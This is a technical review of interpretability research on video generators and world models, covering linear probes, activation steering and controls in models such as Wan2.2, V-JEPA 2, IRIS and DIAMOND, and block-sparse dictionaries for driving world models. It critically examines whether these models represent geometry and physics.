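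One video generator, the Diffusion Forcing Transformer, failed even the first test. In *Geometry Forcing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) froze the model and trained a module to predict depth from its activations, but found no meaningful geometry. This seems to contradict the results for Wan, but the two models differ in design and training, and generators differed widely on the benchmark. *Geometry Forcing* also shows the failure with example reconstructions, which can't be compared directly with the benchmark's error scores.

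### Geometry Forcing: does better geometry make better video?

Wu and colleagues then trained the generator to have activations more like VGGT's. For each patch, a small network f converts the generator's activation h into a prediction of VGGT's activation y. The main extra loss is

L_angle = −cos(y, f(h)),

which is lowest when the two vectors point the same way. A second loss preserves information in their lengths. Neither requires 3D labels, but both depend on what VGGT learned from 3D data. After 2,500 training steps, the generator no longer needs VGGT.

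The videos improved, with the Fréchet Video Distance for 256-frame sequences falling from 364 to 243. The improvement would be stronger evidence that the generator uses geometry if 3D teachers were the only ones that helped. To test whether another kind of teacher would help, the team also tried the image model DINOv2.

| Training | Fréchet Video Distance | Reprojection error | Object consistency, rated by people (1 to 5) |
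|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 364 | 0.3575 | 2.73 |
| Aligned with DINOv2 | 297 | 0.3337 | 3.55 |
| Aligned with VGGT | 243 | 0.3337 | 4.44 |

DINOv2 alone produced more than half of the improvement in the Fréchet Video Distance and exactly the same reprojection error, so much of the benefit may come from having any good teacher. But people judged objects to be more consistent when VGGT was the teacher, so geometry may still add something that the reprojection error doesn't measure.

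Zhu and colleagues saw a similar benefit from applying Geometry Forcing to Wan2.2, which reduced the reprojection error from 8.4 to 6.9 pixels. However, they used VGGT to estimate the geometry of the generated videos. A model trained to resemble VGGT might produce videos that are easier for VGGT to reconstruct, which could account for part of the gain.

None of these results shows that the original generator used 3D information. The extra training changes many weights, and the improvement could come from changes unrelated to the geometry a probe can read. Even showing that the retrained model uses 3D information would require editing its new activations during generation.

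### Editing the camera's path

Zhu and colleagues came closest to such a test. They trained linear probes on Wan2.2 to predict how the camera moves between consecutive frames, then edited the activations while the model generated videos. Their four edits removed the information about change over time, scrambled its order, replaced it with activations from an unrelated video, or inserted activations from a video with similar camera motion. They kept the first frame, prompt and initial noise the same.

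They compared each edit with a control of equal size, made from the activations of other videos. For the three disruptive edits, the effect was

effect = path error after the edit − path error after the control,

where the path error is the difference between the camera's path in the generated video and the path in the real video that supplied the first frame. For the fourth edit, which should reduce the error, they reversed the sign.

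Both the probe's accuracy and the effect of the edits rose and then fell during denoising, and did the same from the early layers to the late ones. In a further experiment, editing only the part of the activation associated with camera motion changed the camera's path much more than an equally large edit to other content did. This is good evidence that Wan2.2 uses camera information, because a general disturbance of the activations should have had similar effects in both cases.

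It is less clear what the information represents. The main score averages all four edits, three of which only disrupt the video, so it doesn't show whether the model would follow a new path chosen by a researcher. A disruptive edit could also make the video harder for the pose estimator to process, and the control only partly addresses this problem.

Zhu and colleagues call the late decline "geometric state forgetting" and treat it as a fault, but their measurements allow a more benign explanation. The camera's path was fixed early in the partly denoised video and did not change afterward. It could therefore be recovered from the input to later steps, where a separate representation may have been less necessary.

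They then trained the model to retain the information, using another 3D network as the teacher, and the reprojection error fell to 6.5 pixels. This suggests that retention helps, although the extra training may have improved the videos in other ways. The choice of layers also seemed to matter. In a smaller test on 32 scenes, training layers 10, 12, 14 and 20 improved a combined score by 3.1% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 5.4%). Three other sets of four layers showed no clear gain. A set of six layers that included all four of these also showed no clear gain, which makes the result harder to explain by location alone.

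In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) changed the motion of an object instead of the camera. They generated videos of a rolling ball with Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 and kept the runs in which the ball rolled left. They then repeated those runs while adding a linear probe's "right" direction to the activations during the noisiest steps. In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than changing the prompt did. Changing the prompt alone reversed it in 30% of runs with Wan.

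Adding the "left" direction never reversed the ball, but in that control the ball was already moving left. Adding a random vector of the same size would better test whether any large edit can reverse it. The successful edit used a separate vector for every position in the video, so it could have worked by specifying where the ball should appear in each frame. Attempts to steer other quantities with a single vector for all positions failed.

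The layer where a quantity is easiest to read also may not be the best place to edit it. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), Kneifl and colleagues added noise to one block at a time during generation and measured how much this changed a probe's score for the video's physical plausibility. The blocks with the most influence were not the ones where plausibility was easiest to decode. For camera motion in Wan2.2, by contrast, influence and ease of decoding rose and fell together.

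No published study appears to have changed the depth of an object or the layout of a room inside a video generator and compared the result with a matched control. Editing the camera's motion could also show whether the generator combines that motion with depth. Turning the camera by 10 degrees at a focal length of 600 pixels should shift objects near the centre of the image by about 106 pixels, whatever their distance. Moving it sideways should shift a chair three metres away twice as far as one six metres away. If an edit meant to move the camera sideways shifted both chairs equally, it would have changed the picture's motion across the screen without moving the camera through a 3D scene.

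## Models that predict what happens next: position and motion in IRIS, DIAMOND and V-JEPA 2

A video generator can draw a rolling ball without tracking it in a form researchers can edit. Tracking matters more in models built for planning, because planning requires predicting where the ball will be after each possible action. Researchers have looked for position and motion in small models that simulate Atari games and in large video encoders such as V-JEPA 2.

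### Ball and paddle in two Atari models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict the next frame of a game so that a game-playing agent can practise on predicted frames. IRIS compresses each 64 × 64 frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, using a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it. Skip connections bypass the bottleneck, carrying detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

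Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, took the true positions from the Atari's memory, and trained linear probes at every layer. The table gives the best R² for Breakout.

| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 |
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 |
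| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 |

We can learn almost nothing about the models from the paddle scores, because the paddle slides along a fixed row of the screen and a weighted sum of the pixels in that row already gives its position.

The ball result looks like better evidence, but its baseline is doubtful. A weighted sum of pixels should locate a bright ball on a dark background too, by weighting each pixel by its column. A strongly negative R² usually indicates overfitting, which is plausible here because a colour frame of this size has 12,288 values, more than the 8,000 frames available to fit each probe. The random network's score of −1.14 for the paddle, which is visible in its input, also suggests a problem with the probe.

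For IRIS, a more useful baseline is the part of the model that produces the tokens, where a probe already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. By Garg's measure, and assuming a perfect score is possible, the transformer added (0.85 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83), or about 12% of the possible improvement.

The score also varied less across layers in IRIS, where it stayed between 0.84 and 0.85 through all ten transformer layers. In DIAMOND, it was as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rose to 0.78 in the last downsampling stage, peaked at 0.81 in the bottleneck, and fell again during upsampling. Zhang suggests that DIAMOND's skip connections carry the low-level detail, so only the bottleneck has to represent the state of the game.

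The linear probe's score falls after the bottleneck, but DIAMOND still encodes the ball's position. At one of the enlarging stages, the linear probe scored −0.27 but a nonlinear one scored 0.91, so the position was there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In Pong, the linear probe scored 0.95 at the same stage, so the peak depends on the game as well as the architecture.

### A larger push changes more in almost any direction

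To test whether IRIS uses these positions, Zhang added the probe's direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at layer 5. Zhang judged the edit's success by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without it, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The divergence rose with the size of α, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concluded that IRIS uses these directions.

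Almost any direction would pass this test. For a small push along a direction v,

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀ F v,

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Unless the predictions ignore v completely, the divergence grows with the square of α. For pushes of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation between α and α² is 0.96. A random direction could therefore produce nearly the same correlation as the ball's.

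The experiment lacks a control using random directions of the same length, like those Plattner and colleagues used for Meltdown. This control matters most for the ball, because the ball directions produced a divergence of only 0.002 at α = 40, compared with 0.033 for the paddle direction, and random directions might well match that smaller effect. A stronger test would decode the predicted tokens into a frame and check that the ball had moved the intended distance while the bricks and paddle stayed in place.

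These games are also two-dimensional, a limit that Zhang acknowledges. The camera never moves and objects don't recede, so an object's position on the screen is its position in the world. A model that stored only a flat layout would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't show whether a predictive model represents depth, or whether it represents an object as staying in place when the viewpoint changes.

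Even on a flat screen, predicting what happens next requires velocity as well as position. Two balls in the same place but moving in opposite directions will be in different places a moment later. Zhang's probes read one frame at a time and were not trained to predict velocity, so they may have missed most of what the IRIS transformer contributes.

### The Physics Emergence Zone in V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied motion directly. They rendered 392 short clips of a ball moving across a floor, seen from above, with every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Another 280 clips showed the ball accelerating. They ran the clips through the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which was trained to fill in hidden pixels in a video, and trained linear probes at every layer.

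Speed and acceleration were readable from the early layers. Direction abruptly became readable about a third of the way through the network, around layer 8 of 24 in the Large version of V-JEPA 2. At a similar depth, probes began to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered clips. In an impossible clip, for example, an object might disappear behind a screen and reappear somewhere else. Joseph and colleagues call this region of the network the Physics Emergence Zone. Probe scores peaked soon after it and declined towards the output.

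Before the zone, early layers already contained fragments of information about direction, tied to particular places in the image, and a probe could combine them by averaging over all the patches. From the zone onwards, a probe could read direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. The transition is therefore better described as direction becoming independent of location than as direction first appearing.

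The encoder receives all 16 frames of a clip at once, so these probes measure motion that the network has already seen. A predictor could use that information, but the probes don't test prediction itself. The camera is also fixed overhead, so direction across the floor is the same as direction across the image.

Joseph and colleagues tested which attention the transition depends on by removing attention between nearby patches in the zone's layers and rescaling the rest. Distance in time is counted in pairs of frames because the encoder merges every two frames into one step. The last column shows accuracy at recognising objects in still images from ImageNet, as a control.

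| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Removing either kind of nearby attention hardly affected information about direction, but removing both almost eliminated it. The network seems to have two routes to this information, so removing only one would have made that route look unimportant. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, so general damage to the activations doesn't explain the loss.

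Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and physical plausibility depend on a shared mechanism, but the table only partly supports this. The edit that destroyed direction left plausibility above chance, while removing attention up to three time steps away reduced plausibility almost to chance (50%) and left direction at 0.83. The two tasks may share some attention heads, but they don't rely on them in the same way. Removing an equal amount of more distant attention would show whether the effect depends on nearness or just on how much attention is removed.

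### One variable or many dimensions?

A physics engine would store the ball's direction as an angle θ, or as the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 does nothing so compact. Part of their evidence comes from individual units in the MLP layers at the end of the zone. Most fitted the formula

activation = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

well, and their preferred directions covered the whole circle, much like direction-sensitive neurons in the visual cortex of primates.

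A ring of such units could still form a compact code, because all of them vary with the same two numbers. The stronger evidence against this comes from an experiment in which the team trained a probe for motion direction, removed the directions in activation space that it used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probes failed, which took about 40 to 50 rounds at the zone and up to 80 near the output.

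A steering experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers took clips covering all eight motion directions and edited their activations to make every clip read as 90 degrees. They checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Before the edit, that probe's readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, while using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

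Both results could also occur if the network held just two numbers and copied them along many directions in activation space. Each round of removal would then delete one copy, and an edit to one copy would leave the others unchanged, as with a chair whose distance is stored in a dozen patches. The experiments show that the direction of motion is spread over many dimensions, but they are weaker evidence that V-JEPA 2 has no single variable for it.

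The steering experiment also measured its effect only with a probe. It shows that an edit can change another probe's output, but not that it would change the future V-JEPA 2 predicts.

### Layer 4 or layer 8?

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports that a probe identified the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. This seems to contradict the emergence zone, because both layers come before the sharp rise that Joseph and colleagues saw. Model size can't explain the difference, since both results come from the 24-layer Large version. The datasets are also broadly similar, with 400 clips in one, 392 in the other, and eight directions in both.

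The scores do measure different things, and choosing among eight directions is easier than predicting a quantity accurately. Suppose a probe's predictions of cos θ and sin θ are always half the true values. The angle is still right, so the probe picks the correct direction in every clip, but its R² is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

An independent reproduction shows how much the other choices matter. Leesangoh's *PEZ Reproduction* rendered new clips using the same recipe and found a similar curve for the Large model, with an R² for direction of 0.326 at layer 0, 0.816 at layer 8 and a peak of 0.876 at layer 16. To get this curve, Leesangoh had to try many settings that the original paper did not specify. The best match came from reading only the last time step, holding out clips by direction and starting region together, and predicting the angle as a single number.

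That last choice makes early layers look worse. A weighted sum handles angles badly because 0 and 315 degrees are neighbouring directions but lie at opposite ends of the scale. When Leesangoh predicted the horizontal and vertical components of the velocity instead, the R² was already 0.527 at layer 0 and reached 0.908 at layer 8. These two components determine the direction, so the rise is real but much less abrupt. No single set of choices reproduced both the velocity and the acceleration results. Because Leesangoh picked the settings that best matched the published curve, the match is weak evidence that the curve is robust.

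Differences in how studies hold out test clips may explain much of the remaining conflict. A probe trained on clips of a ball moving the same way from a nearby starting point can decode the direction from the location-bound fragments in the early layers. If the test clips instead combine a direction with a region where the probe was never trained on it, the probe needs the more general form that appears in later layers. Running both kinds of probe on both sets of clips, with the same clips held out, would show how much of the gap comes from the probe and how much from the clips.

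The two studies agree more about how V-JEPA 2 stores direction than their titles suggest. The "state variable" in *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* occupies about 580 of the 1,024 dimensions (57%), so it is not compact. The team compared its interventions with four matched controls, and the IRIS experiment lacked this kind of comparison. Removing the subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. The ratio was 54 in the larger ViT-H version and 5.3 on real videos from the Kinetics dataset.

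The team also measured how well the subspace transfers to new conditions. The geometric overlap was modest, at 0.35 where 1 is perfect, but the edits kept 99% of their causal effect. This would be expected if the model stores direction redundantly, since different subspaces could then have the same effect. The team intervened on the encoder, as Joseph and colleagues did in their steering, so the results don't establish that V-JEPA 2's predictor relies on this subspace to forecast where the ball goes.

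### Steering a probe with its own direction

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change how plausible an event is according to the internal representations of VideoMAE-base, a smaller model with 12 layers. Alam trained probes to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips, then added the layer-5 probe's direction to every token. Steering towards "impossible" with a strength of 5 raised the probe's average probability that a clip was impossible from 0.595 to 1, and steering the opposite way lowered it to about 0. Alam interprets this as control over the model's physical reasoning.

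The result at layer 5 follows from arithmetic. Adding a linear probe's own direction to an activation always raises the probe's reading, so a large enough push will move every clip to the same side, whatever the network does. Before the edit, the probe already classified about 75% of the test clips as impossible, though only half were, and the positive push moved the rest to that side too.

Alam also added the direction at each of the other layers, always reading the result with the probe at layer 5. Edits at layers 0 to 5 had an effect, and edits at layers 6 to 11 had none. This doesn't show where the model does physical reasoning, because an edit to a later layer can't alter layer 5, and an edit at layer 5 changes the probe's input directly. Only the edits at layers 0 to 4 tested the network. They show that a direction added early is still present at layer 5, which the residual stream makes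 likely for many directions.

Probe accuracy shows no sign of an emergence zone in this model either, since it was 69.8% at layer 0 and 70.1% at layer 5. Alam defines the zone as all layers within five percentage points of the best, which includes even the last layer, at 66.0%. An informative version of the experiment would edit layer 5, measure the effect at the output or in the frames that VideoMAE reconstructs, and compare it with the effect of edits along random directions of equal length.

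### Other models, other depths

The transition at one-third depth is less distinct on other tests. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared V-JEPA models, VideoMAE models and the video generator LTX-Video on two benchmarks. In IntPhys2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a model gets credit only if a probe ranks both possible clips above both impossible ones, which a random ranking would do one time in six. In MVP, the probe must judge both of two nearly identical videos correctly.

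| Best model in each family, attention-based probe | IntPhys2 scenes correct | MVP pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 66.7% | 94.0% |
| VideoMAE | 58.8% | 92.0% |
| LTX-Video | 47.1% | 84.3% |

The V-JEPA family leads on both, but the IntPhys2 test set has only 51 scenes, and the family's lead over VideoMAE there is four scenes. Punzo and colleagues point out that the models also differ in size and training data, which makes it hard to attribute the lead to the training objective.

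They probed each model at a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of its depth. On the original V-JEPA, a small nonlinear probe got 15.7% of IntPhys2 scenes right at a quarter depth, which is about chance, and 45.1% at half depth. This is compatible with a transition at one third of the depth. On MVP, however, the score kept rising to the final layer, from 59.5% to 87.3%, instead of peaking in the middle.

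Scores on MVP depended a good deal on the probe. For the same V-JEPA model, a linear probe judged 48.7% of pairs correctly, a nonlinear one 87.3%, and one with its own attention across space and time 94.0%. Shuffling the frames cut the nonlinear probes' scores by 39% to 61% across the models, so those probes relied on the order of events. On IntPhys2, shuffling left one V-JEPA probe's score unchanged, so that probe must have relied on something other than the path of a moving object.

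Musa, Forghani and colleagues found in *What, Where, and How* that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 were near chance on intuitive physics, although Joseph and colleagues had reported 78.3% on IntPhys. Differences in scoring can produce such gaps. In Leesangoh's tests on IntPhys, a linear probe at layer 0 was 51.9% accurate when it judged clips one at a time and 73.3% accurate when it only had to rank possible and impossible versions of the same scene. At layer 8, the two figures were 73.6% and 100%.

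Camera motion was much easier to read. Musa and colleagues report a ROC AUC above 90 at 60–70% of the network's depth. This is the percentage chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50. Each video's activations also formed a smooth path, and steering along curves fitted to such paths gave smoother videos than steering in straight lines. That comparison doesn't test whether the model itself uses the path.

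A probe can detect a camera pan without using the fact that near objects move across the image faster than far ones, so good camera-motion scores don't imply that the encoder represents 3D space. *Fovea-JEPA* (2026) adds a second branch to compensate for what its developers call the geometric blind spots of JEPA models in recognising camera motion, so it is still unclear whether the encoder represents 3D space.

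Kneifl and colleagues found yet another pattern in video generators. In the three models whose rolling ball they had reversed, they could also read quantities such as speed and gravity from the first few blocks through to the last, with a mild peak in the early to middle blocks. Their baseline was stricter than Zhang's because they compared each score with one from the compressed video that the network receives. For gravity, a single time step of that input gave an R² of at most 0.12 even without noise, while the activations for one time step gave 0.41 to 0.81, so the networks must have combined information across time.

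Averaging over the whole clip hid much of this. A probe that used only the 1–2% of tokens around the object did better than one that averaged over all of them. It also transferred to scenes with a new background, where the whole-clip probes fell to a median R² of 0.03. Differences in how the studies pool tokens could also explain some of the disagreement over depth in V-JEPA 2.

Kneifl and colleagues also found that tokens from before a collision contained information about a ball's speed after it. In Wan, probing the earlier tokens gave 80% of the R² that probing the later ones gave. This doesn't show that the network predicts the speed, because its attention spans the entire clip, including a noisy version of the collision and its aftermath, and the information could have come from the later frames.

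### Readable quantities that resist editing

Small models can be retrained on data with the physics removed. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, did this with JEPAs trained on simulated two-dimensional fluids, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before opening the test data. A linear probe read enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls, with an R² of 0.930, compared with 0.727 for an untrained network. However, R² was 0.026 higher for a JEPA trained on invented dynamics that obey no fluid laws, and 0.043 higher for a model that saw only single frames. The gain over the untrained network evidently did not come from learning to predict real fluid motion.

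Modgil also tried to steer a set of related models that generate images of the flow. A probe found a direction in the activations that tracked the balance between large and small swirls with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving the activations along it barely changed the image. Modgil then built a decoder that received this balance through a small separate code and only a degraded copy through its main input. Moving along one direction of the code changed the balance cleanly in three of five training runs, one short of the four Modgil had set as the threshold. In three runs with an undegraded copy, no direction did. The decoder apparently did not rely on the code when the same information was available through its main input. Redundant copies of motion direction would create the same difficulty in V-JEPA 2.

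Training data can also prevent an edit from changing only one object. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model* (orikabeli) describes an informal experiment on LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million parameters, using scenes in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. Adding a linear probe's direction to the model's representation of a scene moved the arm's position, as read by separate probes, and left most of the scene unchanged. Every edit that moved the block moved the arm nearly as much. In the training data the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder may never have needed to represent their positions separately. Retraining on scenes that place the arm and the block independently would test this explanation.

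## Driving world models: sparse dictionaries and edits that change a plan

A street contains too many things to probe for one at a time, which makes sparse dictionaries attractive. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on three driving world models, networks that both predict a street scene and plan the car's path. They then edited individual dictionary units to see whether the plan changed. Most of their dictionaries use small subspaces as units, because many spatial quantities don't fit a single direction well.

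### Why one concept becomes many units

Suppose a network represents the heading θ of a nearby car along two perpendicular directions, u and v, as

cos θ u + sin θ v.

An SAE whose coefficients can't be negative could cover every heading with four units, two of them active at a time. But training limits the number of active units, so the SAE may do better with many units that each cover a narrow range of headings. With n evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is at most 180/n degrees from any heading, and using only that direction leaves an error of up to sin(180°/n) of the original length. The error is up to 38% with eight directions and up to 10% with 32. A researcher might then count 32 separate concepts, although the network represents only one, the heading.

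A block-sparse featuriser (BSF) treats the whole plane as one unit, called a block. The block's contribution to the activation is

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

with one coefficient for each of its few directions. The length of this contribution shows how strongly the block responds, and its direction within the block shows which heading the car has. The BSF keeps the blocks with the longest contributions and sets the others to zero, so it limits the number of concepts without limiting how each one varies.

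Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) introduced BSFs in *Structuring Sparsity* and tested them on InceptionV1, an older image network. Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that each respond to curves at certain orientations, and SAEs had split the orientations into even narrower ranges. A single BSF block stayed active across all the orientations. On synthetic data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for the best SAE unit. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because an SAE unit has only one direction, and one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle.

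In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made a fairer comparison by grouping SAE units that tended to be active together. On their synthetic data, the average R² was 0.36 for single SAE units, 0.65 for the groups and 0.77 for blocks. Some shapes were still split between two blocks, even when the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as shapes. In dictionaries trained on the image encoders DINOv3 and CLIP, they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen feature. A block is therefore less likely than a direction to be a fragment of a concept, but it can still be one.

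### The activations that the planner reads

Tao and colleagues studied three models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. In each, the planner receives visual information about the street by attending to keys and values computed from visual tokens. The team recorded these tokens just before the keys and values are computed, at three layers of each model, during the first denoising step of the plan. Editing the tokens at this point changes the visual information available to the planner.

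The recordings differ in how closely they relate to prediction. DriveLaW receives four camera frames covering about two seconds, and some of DriveWAM's tokens are for generated future frames. SimWAM plans from one current image without generating future video. Its results therefore concern how it represents the current street scene, even though it is called a world model.

The larger of two training sets, Dataset-Full, contained 68,538 scenes from 109 drives. For each of the nine recording sites, the team trained SAEs with 4,096 units and BSFs with 1,024 blocks of four directions, so each dictionary had 4,096 directions. Every dictionary could use 64 units per token.

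### Neighbouring tokens and a second pass

A road covers many tokens, but an ordinary BSF reconstructs each one separately. The team's version, spatialBSF, lets a block that is active at one token contribute to the tokens around it. If Z_b contains block b's coefficients at every token and D_b its directions, the reconstruction is

X̂ = Σ H_b Z_b D_bᵀ, where H_b = θ₀ I + θ₁ S.

The identity matrix I leaves a contribution where it is, while S passes it to neighbouring tokens with a negative sign. Each block learns its own θ₀ and θ₁. In the interior of a square grid, each token has four neighbours, and S gives each a weight of −1/4. With θ₀ = 0.7 and θ₁ = −0.3, a block that is active at one token adds 0.7 of its output at that token and 0.075 of its output at each neighbour. A positive θ₁ would subtract from the neighbours, which sharpens edges.

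spatialBSF also makes a second pass. It reconstructs the activations once, calculates the error E = X − X̂, and uses the error to adjust the coefficients:

new coefficients of block b = old coefficients + step size × H_bᵀ E D_b.

It then selects 64 blocks again, possibly different ones, and decodes the final reconstruction.

Dictionaries trained on Dataset-Full came to depend heavily on this correction. On a shared set of 100 validation scenes, their first pass had an average R² of −1.09, which is worse than always guessing the mean activation, while the final R² was 0.76. For dictionaries trained on Dataset-Selected, a smaller set of 800 scenes, R² rose only from 0.65 to 0.67. Training penalises only the final error, so it does not push the first pass to be accurate. The blocks selected at the end are therefore the ones to use when interpreting these dictionaries.

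### A labelled graph of the road

To test whether dictionary units correspond to anything on the road, the team built EARS-Graph (Ego-centric Attributed Road Scene Graph). It covers 300 front-camera images from 50 drives in four cities. Each graph has nodes for objects such as lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, and edges for relations such as "ahead of" and "in this lane". The labels come from map data and other networks, and the scores use them as they were before any human review.

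The semantic score averages eleven tasks:

- **Localisation, four tasks.** One dictionary unit has to mark the area covered by cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights. The score is F1, which is 1 for a perfect match.
- **Relations, five tasks.** A linear readout predicts whether, for example, one car is ahead of another or in the same lane.
- **States, two tasks.** A linear readout predicts whether a traffic light is red or green and whether a car is moving.

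For localisation, the researchers chose the best unit and its threshold using 232 images, then tested both on 66 images from other drives. A unit's response can be either its strength (the length of its contribution) or its reading along one direction fitted to the target.

The readouts for the relation and state tasks use the complete reconstruction, averaged over the area of each labelled object, rather than individual units. These tasks, seven of the eleven, therefore measure how much information survives compression, and a high score on "left of" doesn't mean that any block represents that relation.

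Some tasks also have very little test data. The traffic-light states come from 17 lights, five of them red. The task that combines "ahead" with "same lane" has only five positive pairs. Small differences in the overall score therefore mean little.

### Better reconstruction, and sometimes better concepts

The table shows averages over the nine sites for dictionaries trained on Dataset-Full. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries that must also reconstruct the activations on their own. Vanilla and Grassmannian are two of Fel and colleagues' BSF designs.

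| Dictionary | Coefficients per token | Reconstruction (R²) | R² for differences between neighbours | Semantic score, strength | Semantic score, fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 64 | 0.6797 | 0.5773 | 0.5396 | 0.5408 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 64 | 0.6676 | 0.5655 | 0.5669 | 0.5669 |
| Vanilla BSF | 256 | 0.7510 | 0.6702 | 0.5772 | 0.5809 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 256 | 0.7440 | 0.6621 | 0.5874 | 0.5930 |
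| spatialBSF | 256 | 0.7548 | 0.6698 | 0.5889 | 0.5895 |

spatialBSF reconstructs the activations better than the SAE, but its 64 blocks carry 256 coefficients against the SAE's 64. The main comparison has no SAE with 256 active units, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from grouping directions and how much from having four times as many numbers to work with.

Matching the number of active coefficients would not be entirely fair either, because an SAE can choose any combination of directions. Specifying which 256 of 4,096 directions are active takes about 1,376 bits, while specifying 64 of 1,024 four-direction blocks takes about 341. Fel and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries by the total number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy, including the coefficients and the remaining error. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions,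 shorter than an SAE's.

The additions in spatialBSF made little difference to reconstruction. Its R² is only 0.004 higher than the vanilla BSF's, and the vanilla BSF did slightly better on differences between neighbouring tokens. Each result comes from a single training run, so gaps this small may not be reliable.

Better reconstruction also did not always come with better concepts. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than the plain SAE but had a higher semantic score. Tao and colleagues also continued training spatialBSF's encoder to make the first pass more accurate. This raised spatialBSF's semantic score from 0.5889 to 0.5936, although the final reconstruction error grew by 2.45%.

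About four-fifths of spatialBSF's lead over the SAE in the strength score comes from localisation, where its average F1 was 0.348 and the SAE's was 0.238. The two were nearly equal on relations, at 0.724 and 0.714. A block has an advantage in localisation because it can respond along any of four directions. Comparing a block with a group of four SAE units would show how much this advantage matters.

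Even the best units were not precise detectors. With spatialBSF trained on Dataset-Selected, the average strength score was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for large vehicles and 0.05 for traffic lights. The test includes only images that contain the target, so a car unit's score doesn't drop if it also responds to streets without cars.

### Does sharing between neighbours help find roads?

Training spatialBSF without sharing on Dataset-Selected lowered the average F1 from 0.649 to 0.582 for roads, the target that covers the largest continuous area. Other scores changed much less, with cars going from 0.320 to 0.310 and the R² for differences between neighbours staying at 0.562. Removing the second pass had a larger overall effect, lowering the reconstruction R² from 0.670 to 0.597 and the semantic score from 0.579 to 0.532.

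With the trained dictionaries, they also rearranged which tokens received the chosen road block's neighbour contributions. They did not change the block's activity or the detection threshold, and they rescaled the moved contributions to keep their overall size. Average F1 fell from 0.649 to 0.509, and each of the eight rearrangements lowered F1 at all nine sites.

This confirms that the score depends on where the contributions land, but some loss was almost inevitable, because sending road contributions to the wrong tokens marks road where there is none. It doesn't show that the learned sharing captures anything specific about roads. A better test would be to blur the map from the version without sharing and compare the scores, since roads are continuous and blurring alone might improve the score. The result also describes only the dictionary, and doesn't establish whether the driving model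 itself combines neighbouring tokens in this way.

### Other tests of vision dictionaries

Labels like those in EARS-Graph can only test for concepts that someone thought to include. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. They divided images into 16 tiles and had a captioning model describe each one. A language model then read the captions for images that strongly activated an SAE unit, guessed the concept, and used that guess to predict the unit's activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

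They tested 27 combinations of SAE design, image encoder and dataset. All of them reconstructed the encoder's activations well, with an R² of at least 0.89, but their average interpretability scores were low, ranging from 0.02 to 0.43. Standard measures of dictionary quality mostly did not agree with one another or with this score. A unit with a low score may still be meaningful. The captions describe texture, shape and colour, so a unit could track distance consistently and still score badly.

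The evidence that the method matches human judgement is also limited. In a survey of 16 people covering two units, scores based on people's predictions correlated with the language model's at 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

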